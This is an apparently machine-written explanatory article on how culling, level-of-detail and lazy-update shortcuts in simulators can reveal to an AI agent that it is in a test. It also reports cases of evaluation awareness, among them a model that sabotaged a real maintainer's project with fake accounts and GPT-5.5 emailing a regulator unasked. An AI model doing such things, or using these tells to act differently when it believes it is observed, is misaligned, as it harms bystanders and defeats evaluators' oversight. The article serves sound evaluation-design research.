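# Lazy rendering and level-of-detail shortcuts as signs that an AI agent is in a test environment

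## What a test environment computes and what can give it away

A test environment is a simulated or staged setting for measuring how an AI agent behaves, such as a video-game level, a kitchen in a robot simulator or a network of invented companies. Most builders of these environments save work by simulating in detail only what the agent can currently observe, and the rest roughly or not at all. These shortcuts can leave traces that distinguish the test from real use.

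Furnaces in the game Minecraft can leave a trace of this kind. One player complained on Mojira, the game's bug tracker, that after filling a furnace and going to another part of the map, they could "be gone for hours and come home to maybe 5-6 items done". The furnace had stopped while the player was away because, as a reply explains, the game processes smelting, crop growth and similar events only within a certain distance of the player. Another player reported a stalled furnace as a bug after a trip to the Nether, a separate region of the game world. Mojang officially resolved that report, *Spawn chunks do not load most things except redstone*, as "Works As Intended".

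### State, action and observation

An agent and its surroundings take turns. At any moment the surroundings are in some state, meaning everything that is true of them: where the furnace stands, what is in it, how far the smelting has got. The agent receives an observation, which is a partial view of the state (a camera image, say, or a page of text), and chooses an action. The action and the passage of time turn the old state into a new one, the agent receives a new observation, and the round repeats. If *s* stands for the state, *a* for the action, *o* for the observation and *t* for the step, then

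*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and *o*ₜ₊₁ = *O*(*s*ₜ₊₁),

where *T* is the rule by which the world changes and *O* the rule by which it shows itself. Either rule may involve chance. The agent never has *s*. It has only the history of its own observations and actions, and it must infer everything else from that.

Building and running *T* and *O* takes engineering effort and computing time, and the purpose of the test is to see what the agent does. Since the agent can respond only to observations, any work spent on state that never affects an observation is wasted. There is a lot of such state. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, point out that as simulated worlds grow, the visible frame covers an ever smaller fraction of them, leaving most of the world unobserved at any given moment. But state that is out of view now can affect a later observation. The furnace was out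 of view for hours, and what the player saw on returning depended on what *T* should have been doing in between.

On-demand, or lazy, computation works out a part of the world only when an observation requires it. Culling skips objects that cannot affect the current image, such as furniture behind a closed door. Level of detail (LOD) means using a coarser version of an object or process when the observer should not notice the difference. For example, a twelve-sided solid looks like a ball from far enough away.

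Some environments go further and keep hardly any state apart from the record of what the agent has already seen. One kind is the world model, a neural network that generates the next view from past views and the agent's actions. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a cat on a bedroom floor is about to jump onto the bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed, but often it is still on the floor. Ma and colleagues got a similar result with an air mattress that stopped deflating when the light went out.

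Tests of software agents can use a similar shortcut with text. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Petri, an open-source tool for testing how language models behave. The target model, which is the one under test, calls a tool, perhaps to list the files in a directory. A second language model, the simulator model, then writes what the tool returns. The directory need not exist. The simulator model writes the listing only when the target model requests it, and later listings will agree with it only if the simulator model keeps them consistent.

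### What counts as a tell

A tell is a regularity in the observations that is more likely in a test environment than in real use. The definition concerns probabilities, so the size of a tell is a ratio: how often the feature *f* occurs in tests, divided by how often it occurs in real use. The ratio fixes how far an observer should change its mind:

P(test | *f*) / P(real | *f*) = [P(*f* | test) / P(*f* | real)] × [P(test) / P(real)].

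Suppose a feature appears in 10% of test sessions and 2% of real ones, making it five times as likely in a test. On seeing it, an agent that put the chance of a test at 50% should raise it to 83%, while an agent that started at 1% should go only to about 5%. Weak signs also add up, since ten independent features that are each 1.3 times as likely in a test together multiply the odds of a test by almost 14. This may be part of why even small and subtle mismatches with production can make a model aware of an evaluation, as OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns.

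On this definition, even an obvious fault may not be a tell. Real websites time out and real log files contain junk, and if they do so as often as simulated ones, these faults don't help an agent distinguish the two. Slightly too even response times, though hard to notice, may be a strong tell.

A model can easily mistake something real for part of a simulation. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer who had no connection with the exercise, and described that person as a simulated persona. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the episode in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* and asked the model whether the maintainer was real. Its most common bad argument for "simulated" was that the maintainer's project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds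 instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such an assistant have the same file, so it is about as likely to appear in a real project as in a simulated one. Mythos 5 also cited the match between the project's subject and the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme and would have found a match either way. In a few answers, it treated consistent dates across independent websites as a sign of a well-made fake internet, although such consistency is, if anything, evidence that the internet is real.

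Whether a feature is a tell also depends on what real use contains. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had a judge compare test transcripts with 30 real sessions, 10 of which were labelled for misaligned conduct, "so that misbehaviour is not itself a tell". If none of the real sessions had contained misconduct, the judge could have identified many of the tests by looking for it. Real use can also look like a test. In OpenAI's production traffic, false alarms came largely from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

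### Existing, being detectable and making a difference

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims: that a regularity exists, that an agent can detect it, and that the agent acts differently because of it. Evidence for any one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

*SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models control a simulated robot. Its camera frames are not photorealistic, which should distinguish them from real camera images, yet the models rarely remark that their surroundings are simulated. They may still notice without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but brought the subject up unprompted far less often.

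A model can also detect a test without changing its behaviour. In one *SayDo* episode, a model facing a hazardous pour reasoned that "the environment is a simulated eval" and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then reasoned that the operator's instruction was explicit and that pouring was probably the intended behaviour in the evaluation, so it poured. One episode is little evidence of how common this is, but it shows that a model's behaviour in a test it has recognised can depend on its guess about what the test rewards, which can lead it to behave well or badly.

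*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, notes that shallow formatting cues may also change a model's behaviour even when it has no reusable internal representation of being tested. The study used 5,733 prompts to separate two factors that normally go together, a prompt's format (benchmark-like or casual) and its actual use (test or real). On these prompts, several models that had seemed able to tell tests from real use dropped to about chance, because they had been detecting features such as multiple-choice formatting. For a test builder, this means that a detection score may measure sensitivity to format, and a model that reacts to format will raise false alarms when real users write that way. Across the experiments, the various measures of awareness were only weakly linked, with one significant correlation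 out of fifteen.

A model may also claim that its surroundings are fake without basing the claim on any regularity in them. Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the attack continue. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the needs of the task shape the belief. If they are right, a builder who reads such a transcript and looks for the flaw that gave the test away may have no flaw to find.

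### Simulated surroundings and being tested

A model has simulation awareness when it judges that some or all of its surroundings are not real, and evaluation awareness when it judges that it is being tested. The two tend to occur together, but either can occur alone.

A programmer might ask an agent to try out a billing script on a practice database of made-up customers. If the agent remarks that the customers are fake, it is right, even though nobody is testing the agent and the programmer just wants a working script. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Some of those judgements were presumably correct, since developers often run agents against mock services.

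The UK AISI incident was the reverse case, a test that ran on live systems. Mythos 5 was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player must break into a network and recover a hidden piece of data, and it had access to the real internet. It knew about the exercise but mistook the maintainer for part of it. It submitted a malicious code change and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it. A model with an accurate picture would have had evaluation awareness but no simulation awareness about the maintainer. When Järviniemi and colleagues later ran models through fully simulated challenges of the same type, Mythos 5 once made the opposite mistake. It examined a security certificate and concluded that it was talking to the real GitHub, the code-hosting site, when it was actually talking to a language model.

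The two judgements can bias a result in opposite directions, which is the main reason for Järviniemi and colleagues to measure them separately. The test overstates the danger if a model does things it would not do to a real person because it thinks its victim is imaginary, and understates it if the model behaves better than usual because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. The model's belief about the purpose of the test therefore matters. Mythos 5 plainly knew it was in a hacking exercise, but it raised the possibility that its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) was being tested in only 2% of the simulated runs.

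### Tells from the environment and tells from the task

An environment tell comes from the surroundings, such as a directory listing that contradicts an earlier one or a user who never makes a typing error. A task tell comes from what the scenario requires of the agent or presents to it, and the standard example is a temptation that is too convenient. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when a scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. Any one of these could happen in an office, but an assistant that meets all three in a short session has some reason to wonder whether it is being tested.

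Souly and colleagues separated clues in the task from clues in the environment. They took records of their own staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, summarised the tasks, and had a simulator model restage them in an improved test environment, so that only the environment differed. Models asked to pick out the staged version did little better than chance. The researchers then put scenarios about sabotaging safety research into the same environment. Models could tell these from real sessions, and often cited the high stakes. So most of the remaining clues came from the task.

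Culling, level of detail and on-demand computation are features of the environment rather than the task. Even if a builder computed every room in full at all times, the implausible temptation in one of them would remain. The environment and the task are not completely separate, though. Souly and colleagues complain that a simulator model without enough guidance will give the target model "suspiciously convenient" tools, which are part of the environment but exist because of the task.

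A task tell does no harm if real use contains the same tasks in the same proportion. Suspicion would then arise as often in real use as in the test, and the test would remain a fair sample. Souly and colleagues make this argument themselves, and it is sound, but the condition is hard to meet because many of the risks that evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. Making the scenario more ordinary can also weaken the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the simulator model revise each of its moves until the target model judged it more like real use. The audits became more realistic, but for all four target models they also drifted away from the behaviour the simulator model had been instructed to probe. GPT-5.5 no longer encountered the combination of wrongdoing, a blunt order and absent humans, and it raised its concerns through the normal channels.

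## Drawing only what the camera sees

A large simulated world contains far more than a computer can draw in the time it has for each image. *Automatic Testing and Validation of Level of Detail Reductions Through Supervised Learning* (Tamm, Shamon and colleagues, 2022) describes video-game scenes with several thousand detailed objects, some made of millions of polygons (flat faces, usually triangles). At 60 images a second, the engine (the software that runs and draws the world) has under 17 milliseconds for each image, so it leaves out whatever it can.

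Unlike the stopped furnace, these savings affect only the observation rule *O*, not the state of the world. A chair behind the camera still exists and can still fall over, even though the engine isn't drawing it. The engine could also stop updating the chair, but that is a separate choice.

### How an engine chooses what to draw

Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine, runs several culling methods in sequence, starting with the one that takes the least computation. Epic Games' *Visibility and Occlusion Culling in Unreal Engine* lists the order as distance, view frustum, precomputed visibility and then occlusion. Distance culling drops objects farther away than a set limit.

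The view frustum is the region of space that the camera can show, a pyramid with its tip cut off, bounded by six planes. To avoid checking every triangle against these planes, the engine encloses each object in an invisible sphere with centre *c* and radius *r*. Let *n* be the arrow of length one that points inward from a plane at right angles, and let *D* be the number that fixes the plane's position. For any point *x*, the quantity *n*·*x* + *D* is then its distance from the plane, positive on the inner side and negative on the outer side. The engine skips the object if

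*n*·*c* + *D* < −*r*

for any of the six planes, since the whole sphere is then outside. Take a chair whose sphere has a radius of 0.6 metres. If the centre is 0.5 metres outside the left-hand plane, part of the chair may still be in view and the engine draws it. At 0.7 metres the engine skips it. The test sometimes keeps an object that is just outside a corner of the frustum, where the sphere overlaps two planes without touching the visible region, but it never drops one that is in view.

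Many objects inside the frustum are hidden behind something else. If the walls of a building never move, the engine's tools can work out in advance what is visible from where. They divide the space into cells and store a potentially visible set for each one, which lists everything a camera anywhere in that cell could see. At runtime, the engine only has to look up the list for the camera's current cell.

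The engine must check during the run whether moving objects are hidden behind other surfaces, a step called occlusion culling. The graphics processor keeps a depth buffer, which records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. The engine compares an object's bounding box with this buffer and skips the object if the box is behind the recorded surface at every pixel it covers.

The last saving, back-face culling, skips individual triangles that face away from the camera. The camera can't see these triangles if the object is solid and opaque, and they make up about half of a typical closed object. A triangle faces away when (*V* − *P*)·*N* ≥ 0, where *P* is the camera's position, *V* is a corner of the triangle and *N* is the direction its outer side faces.

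### Why exact culling leaves no trace in the picture

A culling method is conservative if it skips only surfaces that could not have contributed to the image. Conservative culling leaves directly visible surfaces unchanged, pixel for pixel. At each pixel, the engine keeps the opaque surface nearest the camera. A surface that is behind another at every pixel it covers is never the nearest, so removing it beforehand doesn't change which surfaces the engine keeps.

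For these surfaces, every possible image is exactly as likely with culling as without it. Culling therefore doesn't change the ratio that defines a tell, and an agent can't learn from any number of such images whether the engine is drawing the room behind it. Only the time the engine takes to produce each image may differ.

The argument holds only under certain conditions, and engines break them in ordinary use. Back-face culling is exact only for closed, opaque objects with the camera outside them. If a simulator lets a drone's camera slip inside a wall, all the wall's triangles face away from the camera and the wall disappears. "Aggressive" potentially visible sets save more work by leaving out some things that are visible. Distance culling isn't conservative either, because it can remove a distant mug that still covers a pixel or two.

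Occlusion culling can also lag behind the camera. Unreal reads the result of each visibility test one frame after running it, and Epic Games warns that objects can "pop" into view if the camera moves very fast. A drone that turns a corner quickly may get one image of an empty room before the furniture appears. *Occlusion Culling*, an older manual for the Unigine engine, lists a setting for how many frames such an update takes, so the delay can be longer than one frame.

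### Shadows, reflections and other sensors

An object outside the frame can still change what is inside it. Suppose a person stands behind a robot, in front of a lamp, and casts a shadow on the workbench the robot is looking at. Engines commonly compute shadows by drawing the scene a second time from the lamp's position, to find which surfaces its light reaches first. The shadow appears only if that second drawing includes the person. If the engine reuses the list of objects left after culling for the camera, the person is missing and the workbench is fully lit.

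The remedy is to cull separately for each light, and engines have controls for this, such as Unigine's separate switch for shadow occlusion culling. A smaller mismatch can remain when the shadow is drawn from a different version of the object than the camera image. According to a technical account of Unreal's Nanite system reposted on Gcores, the engine sets a shadow's level of detail based on the pixels of the shadow map, not those of the camera image.

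Reflections reveal this shortcut more readily because one popular method, screen-space reflection, reuses the image the engine has just drawn. For each shiny pixel, the engine follows the reflected ray through the depth buffer until it meets a surface, then copies that surface's colour. If the surface isn't in the image, there is nothing to copy. eagledocs' *Screen Space Reflections*, a game-engine manual, says that off-screen objects won't appear in reflections, and an object half in the frame can have half a reflection. Engines try to make the loss less noticeable. In *Screen Space Reflections (SSR) Falloff*, a thread on Unreal's forum, a contributor explains that the reflection fades into the next available source, typically a stored picture of the surroundings. For the same purpose, the 3D program Blender has a setting that fades out reflected pixels near the edge of the screen, according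 to its manual page *Screen Space Reflections*.

Fading hides the hard edge but doesn't correct the error. The light that reaches a camera from a given direction depends on where the camera is, not on which way it points. A robot that tilts its camera down towards a polished kitchen floor should still see the wall cupboards reflected there after the cupboards have left the frame. With screen-space reflection, their reflections fade as the camera tilts. Unlike the error from a late occlusion test, this one lasts as long as the robot keeps looking down, and it recurs every time. It would hardly ever happen in a real kitchen, so an agent that noticed it would have strong evidence that the kitchen was simulated.

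How much this affects tests depends on the simulator and its settings. *FlightGoggles* (2019), a drone simulator, offers six quality profiles for one of its environments, and the three lowest have no real-time reflections. The simulator *HyperDrone* (2026) uses ray tracing, which follows light paths through the scene itself. Its highest quality mode can show a picture on the wall reflected in a table top, while its medium mode has more limited reflections and its lowest mode has no textures.

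A second sensor can reveal rendering shortcuts that don't show in the camera image. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, often in every direction, so a simulated lidar often needs the geometry behind the camera. If it used only the objects left after culling for the camera, it would report empty space where a wall should be. Culling normally skips drawing an object without deleting it, so a builder can avoid this error by giving each sensor its own visibility test.

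Keeping the shapes consistent is harder. Epic Games' *Nanite Technical Details* describes a coarse "fallback mesh" that Unreal generates for each highly detailed object. The camera image shows the detailed version, but ray-traced reflections and the more exact kind of collision test use the coarse one by default. A robot might therefore see fine carving on a table leg but feel a smooth post, or close its gripper on a surface slightly offset from the visible one. A simulated lidar that traced its rays against the fallback mesh would differ from the camera image in the same way. Builders can raise the fallback mesh to full detail by keeping all of its triangles and setting the permitted error to zero, but they then lose the saving.

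### Coarser shapes at a distance

Culling leaves many objects that are in view but far away. A car 200 metres away is about 20 pixels long in a typical image, however many triangles its model has. Artists or software therefore prepare several versions of an object. LOD0 is the original, and LOD1, LOD2 and so on have progressively fewer triangles. The engine switches to a coarser version as the object gets farther from the camera.

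The size of the resulting error in the image follows from simple geometry. At distance *d*, a camera with vertical field of view *θ* takes in a vertical stretch of 2*d*·tan(*θ*/2) metres. If the image is *h* pixels tall, each metre at that distance covers *h* / (2*d*·tan(*θ*/2)) pixels. Let *ε* be the largest gap, in metres, between the surface of the coarse version and that of the original. The projected error *ρ*, in pixels, is then

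*ρ* = *εh* / (2*d*·tan(*θ*/2)).

Suppose the coarse version of a statue differs from the original by up to 5 centimetres, and the camera has a 60° field of view and an image 1,080 pixels tall. The error shrinks to one pixel at about 47 metres, so switching to the coarse version there seems sensible. If the engine stores that distance as a fixed number and the camera then zooms in to 10°, the statue stays coarse and the error grows to about 6.6 pixels. Players sometimes notice the same fault when they look through a sniper scope.

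| Camera | Error at 47 m | Distance at which the error is one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,080 pixels, 60° | 1.0 pixel | 47 m |
| 1,080 pixels, 10° | 6.6 pixels | 309 m |
| 2,160 pixels, 60° | 2.0 pixels | 94 m |
| 512 pixels, 60° | 0.5 pixels | 22 m |

The same formula applies to distance culling if culling is treated as an empty level of detail, so that *ε* is the size of the whole object. A mug 10 centimetres tall that disappears at 47 metres is about two pixels tall at that distance through the 60° lens, and would be about 13 pixels tall through the 10° lens.

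A builder can avoid the zoom fault by choosing the level of detail by an object's size in the image instead of its distance. Tamm and colleagues describe this method as less sensitive to resolution and field of view, and *FlightGoggles* uses it to choose among three versions of each object. A test environment with a fixed camera may not need it. The risk of the fault is greatest when someone tunes the distances for one camera and then gives the agent another, such as a robot's narrow-lens inspection camera.

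### Popping and how engines hide it

A coarse statue may look fine until the engine replaces it and its outline and shading change in a single frame. This change, called popping, is easy to notice. Real statues don't change shape when a viewer reaches a certain distance, so a visible pop is a better clue than the slightly wrong shape before it.

Engines can spread the change over time, either by fading one version into the other or by sliding the corners of the triangles to their new positions (geomorphing). A one-pixel shift spread over half a second at 60 frames a second is about 0.03 pixels a frame. This takes extra computation, since the engine has to draw both versions during a fade, and Tamm and colleagues caution that such techniques might not even reduce the drawing time.

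If a hovering drone drifts back and forth across the 47-metre line, the statue flickers between its two versions. The usual fix is to use separate switching distances, so that an approaching camera gets the detailed version at 45 metres and a retreating one keeps it until 49. Between those distances, the image depends on where the camera has been. Two drones hovering at the same spot 47 metres away, one after approaching and the other after retreating, would record slightly different images of the statue. With errors of about a pixel, this is a faint clue at best, but blending doesn't remove it because blending only smooths sudden changes.

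Newer systems adjust detail within an object instead of switching the whole object. Nanite, in Unreal Engine 5, divides each surface into small clusters. According to *Streaming, Level of Detail, and Occlusion*, course notes from the University of Illinois, each cluster has a version with about 100 triangles and another with about 50, and the software stores the error that the simplification introduces. A cluster's borders keep their shape when its inside changes, so neighbouring clusters at different levels meet without cracks. The engine picks the level whose error matches one pixel in the current view. When the camera in the worked example zooms in, the statue should therefore gain detail one cluster at a time.

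Epic Games' *Nanite Virtualized Geometry in Unreal Engine* calls loss of quality "rare or non-existent", especially when the level of detail changes. This is the developer's description of its own product, and its technical pages list exceptions. Nanite loads detail from disk on demand, so detail can appear late. If too little memory is set aside for it, the loading may never settle, even when the camera is still. If a scene has more clusters than the engine has room to process, pieces of geometry can blink or go missing. A builder who relies on Nanite to remove pops should check these limits on the machines that will run the test, which may have less memory than the one used to design it.

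Popping also occurs in scenes that use no levels of detail. Gaussian splatting rebuilds a real place from photographs as a cloud of soft, semi-transparent blobs, which the engine sorts by distance before blending them. *ArtifactWorld* (2026) traces popping in such scenes mainly to intersecting blobs that swap places in this order as the camera moves. A builder who uses splatting to make a test look more like the real world may therefore introduce popping.

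### Thresholds for human eyes

Developers judge all these choices by what a person looking at a screen would notice. Tamm and colleagues write that the aim is to switch to the coarse version as early as possible without drawing the player's attention. In the Unreal forum thread, a developer who had tried to repair the fading reflections settled for a skylight that was "good enough for me to not notice".

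Some savings are possible because people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. *Managing level of detail through head-tracked peripheral degradation*, a 1990s study posted online in 2025, concerns headsets that show less detail away from the centre of the view. Detail could often be halved without significantly affecting people's performance in a demanding search task. A neural network that receives the whole image at one resolution does not lose sharpness towards the edges, so the degraded border is as visible to it as the middle.

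A machine may also pick up on patterns that people overlook at high resolution. *HyperDrone* raises this concern about aliasing, the jagged edges and false patterns that result from drawing fine detail with too few pixels. It calls aliasing "an unnatural effect that the neural networks could overfit to", but does not measure whether they do.

A model can also see less detail than a person would. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models follow the consequences of a robot's actions, shrank every image to 512 by 512 pixels before showing it to a model. At that size, a one-pixel error in a 1,080-pixel image is about half a pixel, as the last row of the table shows. Builders should therefore base the thresholds on the image that reaches the model, after any shrinking or cropping.

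### Whether agents notice

No published experiment seems to have varied culling or level of detail alone and tested whether an agent noticed. The closest evidence comes from software that game studios train to find culling and level-of-detail faults.

Tamm and colleagues, who worked with the game company Electronic Arts, tested a network on pairs of images of the same object. In the second image the camera had moved back a little, and in half of the pairs the object had also been replaced with a coarser version. The task was to identify the pairs with a replacement. Accuracy was about 99% on new objects of familiar kinds, but the network was much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds. After training on 65 rocks, for instance, a network scored 89% on small pines but only 56% on tree stumps (guessing would give 50%). The experiment shows that the replacements leave a learnable signal in the pixels,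 but not that the network outperforms people, since the researchers didn't limit the test to changes that people miss.

*A Hybrid Co-Finetuning Approach for Visual Bug Detection in Video Games* (Yi, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, built at Microsoft's Xbox studios, for pops in moving scenes. The detector received the differences between successive frames and had to mark where an object had abruptly changed its detail, appeared or vanished. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.98 in an experimental park scene where the researchers had planted the faults, 0.53 in an indoor shooter demo and 0.45 in a released commercial game. The detector did poorly in the commercial game even though the training set for each game contained thousands of labelled pops. However, it had to locate each pop, which is a stricter test than simply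 noticing one.

General-purpose models have no such training. For *RefGlitch-Bench*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a shooter game, including missing objects and wrong lighting, which bad culling tends to produce. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 34% of the faulty frames when shown them one at a time. In one, it described a robot as complete although an arm was missing. When it was also given a clean frame of a similar view for comparison, it caught 64% and flagged roughly 10% of the clean frames. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given the same help, caught 98% but also flagged about 70% of the clean frames. With this help, GPT-5 was thus more than six times as likely to flag a faulty frame as a clean one, and Gemini only about 1.4 times as likely. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

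Models sometimes identify such faults unaided. In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (2026), a study of 41 hours of gameplay video, the small model gpt-4.1-mini flagged a rectangular shadow on a cliff because "real shadows would follow the contours of the rock more snugly". But all of these systems were told to look for faults. An agent making coffee has no such instruction, and may not see enough frames to catch a pop. In the simulator episodes of *SayDo*, the model saw camera frames only from its last three turns, and each turn was a whole action such as picking up or pouring. A change that takes a sixtieth of a second falls between two such frames. For agents of this kind, lasting errors such as a missing reflection are probably more revealing than popping, though nobody has tested this.

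Studies that change the rendering mostly measure how well a model performs. Wang and colleagues found that different rendering settings made no significant difference to GPT-5 mini's scores, whereas camera angles and lenses unlike human vision lowered them. A model might perform equally well under two rendering settings and still recognise the images from one as artificial. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) compared eight levels of image quality, but the levels combined changes to lights, shadows and edge smoothing, so it is hard to attribute any effect to just one of them.

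The missing experiment would not be difficult to build. *AI Playground* (2020), a tool for Unreal Engine, can already change an object's level of detail, its reflections or the smoothing of edges while leaving everything else the same. A researcher could record the same camera path with and without one shortcut, ask a model whether each recording came from a real camera, and separately compare how agents behave in the two versions. The experiment would also need real footage, because real cameras have faults such as dropped frames and sudden changes of exposure, and a model might mistake a pop for one of them. Pops may not be a sign of a test for an agent whose real use is playing video games, since they also occur in normal operation.

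Even a positive result might matter little in today's robot tests. If the artificial look of the frames in *SayDo* is already a thousand times as likely in a test as in real use, an agent that recognises it learns almost nothing more from a missing reflection. Culling and level of detail matter more as the rest of the image starts to look like a photograph, because their errors can then be among the few left.

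## Updating only what is near the agent

Besides culling, an engine can save work on *T*, the rule by which the world changes, by not updating things the agent can't currently observe. This has larger consequences than culling because it affects what the agent finds later. If the engine merely doesn't draw a burning candle while the agent is away, the candle still burns down, and the agent finds it shorter on returning. If the engine doesn't update the candle either, it stays the same height however long the agent is away.

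In an early version of the idea, Carlson and Hodgins (1997), in *Simulation levels of detail for real-time animation*, kept every creature running but simulated it more crudely when it mattered less to the viewer or the action. The cruder simulations used fewer moving joints or didn't calculate forces. CARLA (2020), an open-source simulator for self-driving software, added a similar option in version 0.9.9. When it is on, cars more than 50 metres from the agent's vehicle move by small teleports, with only basic calculations of acceleration, according to CARLA's *Traffic Manager* manual page. A car at that distance is still about 28 pixels tall in a 1,080-pixel-high image with a 60° field of view, so an agent could in principle see that distant cars never skid or rock on their suspension.

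Chenney and Forsyth, in *View-Dependent Culling of Dynamic Systems in Virtual Environments*, went further and stopped solving the equations of motion for anything out of view. They identified two problems, consistency and completeness. Consistency means that an observer who looks away from something and back shouldn't find a contradiction. Completeness means that things out of view must still be able to come into view. If balls are bouncing around a room and the engine stops each one as it leaves the view, a fixed camera will show fewer and fewer balls.

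Suppose a household robot lights a candle near a curtain, leaves the room for ten minutes and comes back. The candle burns down by 4 millimetres while the robot is away. A window is open, and each minute there is a 5% chance that a gust blows the curtain into the flame for a second and sets it alight. If the simulator keeps computing the whole room during the robot's absence, the robot finds a fire or its remains on about 40% of its returns (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A builder can avoid computing those ten minutes in full by freezing the candle and the curtain, advancing them in large steps, deleting and recreating them, or replacing them with a statistical summary.

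### Freezing

An engine that freezes an object stores its last state and continues from there when the agent returns. The robot finds the candle exactly as tall as before and the curtain unburnt. Objects in a frozen world change only while the agent is nearby, however much time passes. A single return can reveal this, because a real candle gets shorter when it burns for ten minutes. But the robot would have to remember the candle's height to within a few millimetres and know how long it was away. If the engine also freezes the clock on the wall, everything in the room is consistent, and only a clock outside the room shows the gap.

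Minecraft, which researchers often use to test agents, freezes most of its world and updates only the area near the player. The game divides the map into chunks of 16 by 16 blocks. According to *Chunk*, a Minecraft Wiki article copied on wiki.ronlab.site, a Java edition game with a simulation distance of 5 chunks and a render distance of 10 keeps animals and other moving things active in the 11 by 11 chunks around the player. In a ring one chunk wide around that square, water still flows and crops still grow, but animals stand still. Beyond the ring, almost everything stops.

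Things that cross these borders stop partway through what they were doing. An animal that walks out of the active area halts at the edge and walks on when the player comes closer. Fire spreads to the first flammable block outside and pauses there, so a forest fire could end in a straight line along a chunk border. In the Bedrock edition, lit TNT that flies into an inactive chunk disappears in mid-air and later resumes its flight and countdown. If an explosion destroys the block under sand in an inactive chunk, the sand hangs in the air until the chunk becomes active.

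An agent may not have to look away to notice this, since players can see farther than the game simulates. In Mojang's *Raid waves can spawn outside of simulation distance*, a player reported raiders who appeared far from the village and stood there until the player walked towards them. Mojang's *Entities that die outside of simulation distance remain frozen* describes creatures stuck partway through their death animation. Mojang has fixed both faults, but creatures beyond the simulation distance still freeze by design.

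On its large maps, the simulator CARLA freezes cars and pedestrians, called actors, that are beyond a set distance from the agent's vehicle (2 kilometres in the manual's example). One of these maps covers 400 square kilometres, according to *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (corkyw10, 2021). CARLA's *Large maps overview* explains that these dormant actors still exist, but the simulator doesn't draw them and normally doesn't compute their physics. Drawing and physics resume when the agent comes back within range.

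When a car becomes dormant, CARLA saves its state in a record defined in *ActorData.cpp*. The record includes position, velocity, steering and pedal commands, lights and speed limit, but not the time at which the car became dormant. The simulator then destroys the engine's copy of the car and builds a new one from the record when the car wakes. A car that became dormant at 50 km/h should therefore continue at 50 km/h from the same spot, whether a second or an hour has passed. Pushing the car while it is dormant has no effect, because CARLA ignores forces on dormant actors. The code that wakes pedestrians still contains a to-do comment about handling the timer that starts when a pedestrian dies.

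An agent that drove away for ten minutes and returned to find the same moving cars in the same places would have very strong evidence of a simulation. But it can't observe this on a test route that never doubles back, and CARLA's smaller maps have no dormant actors at all. Builders should also check how their map loads, because according to CARLA's *LargeMapManager.cpp*, the component that manages dormant actors shuts down in worlds that use Unreal's newer method of loading maps in pieces.

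### Catching up in large steps

If the engine stores the time along with an object's last state, it can later work out how long the object has gone without an update and advance it by that much. *Perceptually Realistic Behavior through Alibi Generation* (Sunshine-Hill and Badler, 2010) describes this method in its review of earlier work on crowds. Sung, Gleicher and Chenney (2004) froze simulated people who were out of view and moved them forward in large, infrequent steps, so that they seemed to have carried on as normal. The role-playing game Neverwinter Nights had already used both freezing and large steps for characters the player couldn't see.

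Because the candle burns at a steady rate, one ten-minute step gives it the right height. The fire is harder to simulate because the curtain touches the flame for only a second at a time. If the engine checks for contact only at the end of the step, it will find it about once in 1,200 returns. Large steps reproduce slow, steady changes but miss nearly all brief events, including those with lasting effects.

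The robot learns little from returning once to an unburnt curtain. This happens 60% of the time in the full simulation and almost always with the large step, so the shortcut makes it only about 1.7 times as likely. Ten such returns, each after lighting a new candle, would be almost 170 times as likely with the shortcut. An agent can't collect this evidence in one short episode, but it could if it remembered many episodes.

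Shorter steps catch more of the contacts, but the engine still has to do the skipped work when the object comes back into view. Chenney and Forsyth warn that the frame rate drops sharply when the camera sweeps over a complex object that has been out of view for a while. In a simulator that runs in real time, an agent could infer from the length of the pause how much the engine had to catch up on. Chenney and Forsyth shorten the pause by computing some of the motion ahead of time, which spreads the work over many frames without reducing the total. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulator advances by one fixed step at a time, so a slow computation takes no simulated time, and only an agent with access to an outside clock could notice it.

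### Deleting and recreating

Some engines store only the instructions for recreating an object. The description of the robot's room might include a lit candle of standard height beside the curtain, and the engine might rebuild the room from that description whenever the robot enters. The candle would then be back at full height, and it would be beside the curtain even if the robot had moved it to a safe place before leaving. In a safety test, this would undo the precaution the builder wanted to measure, and the room would no longer match the robot's memory.

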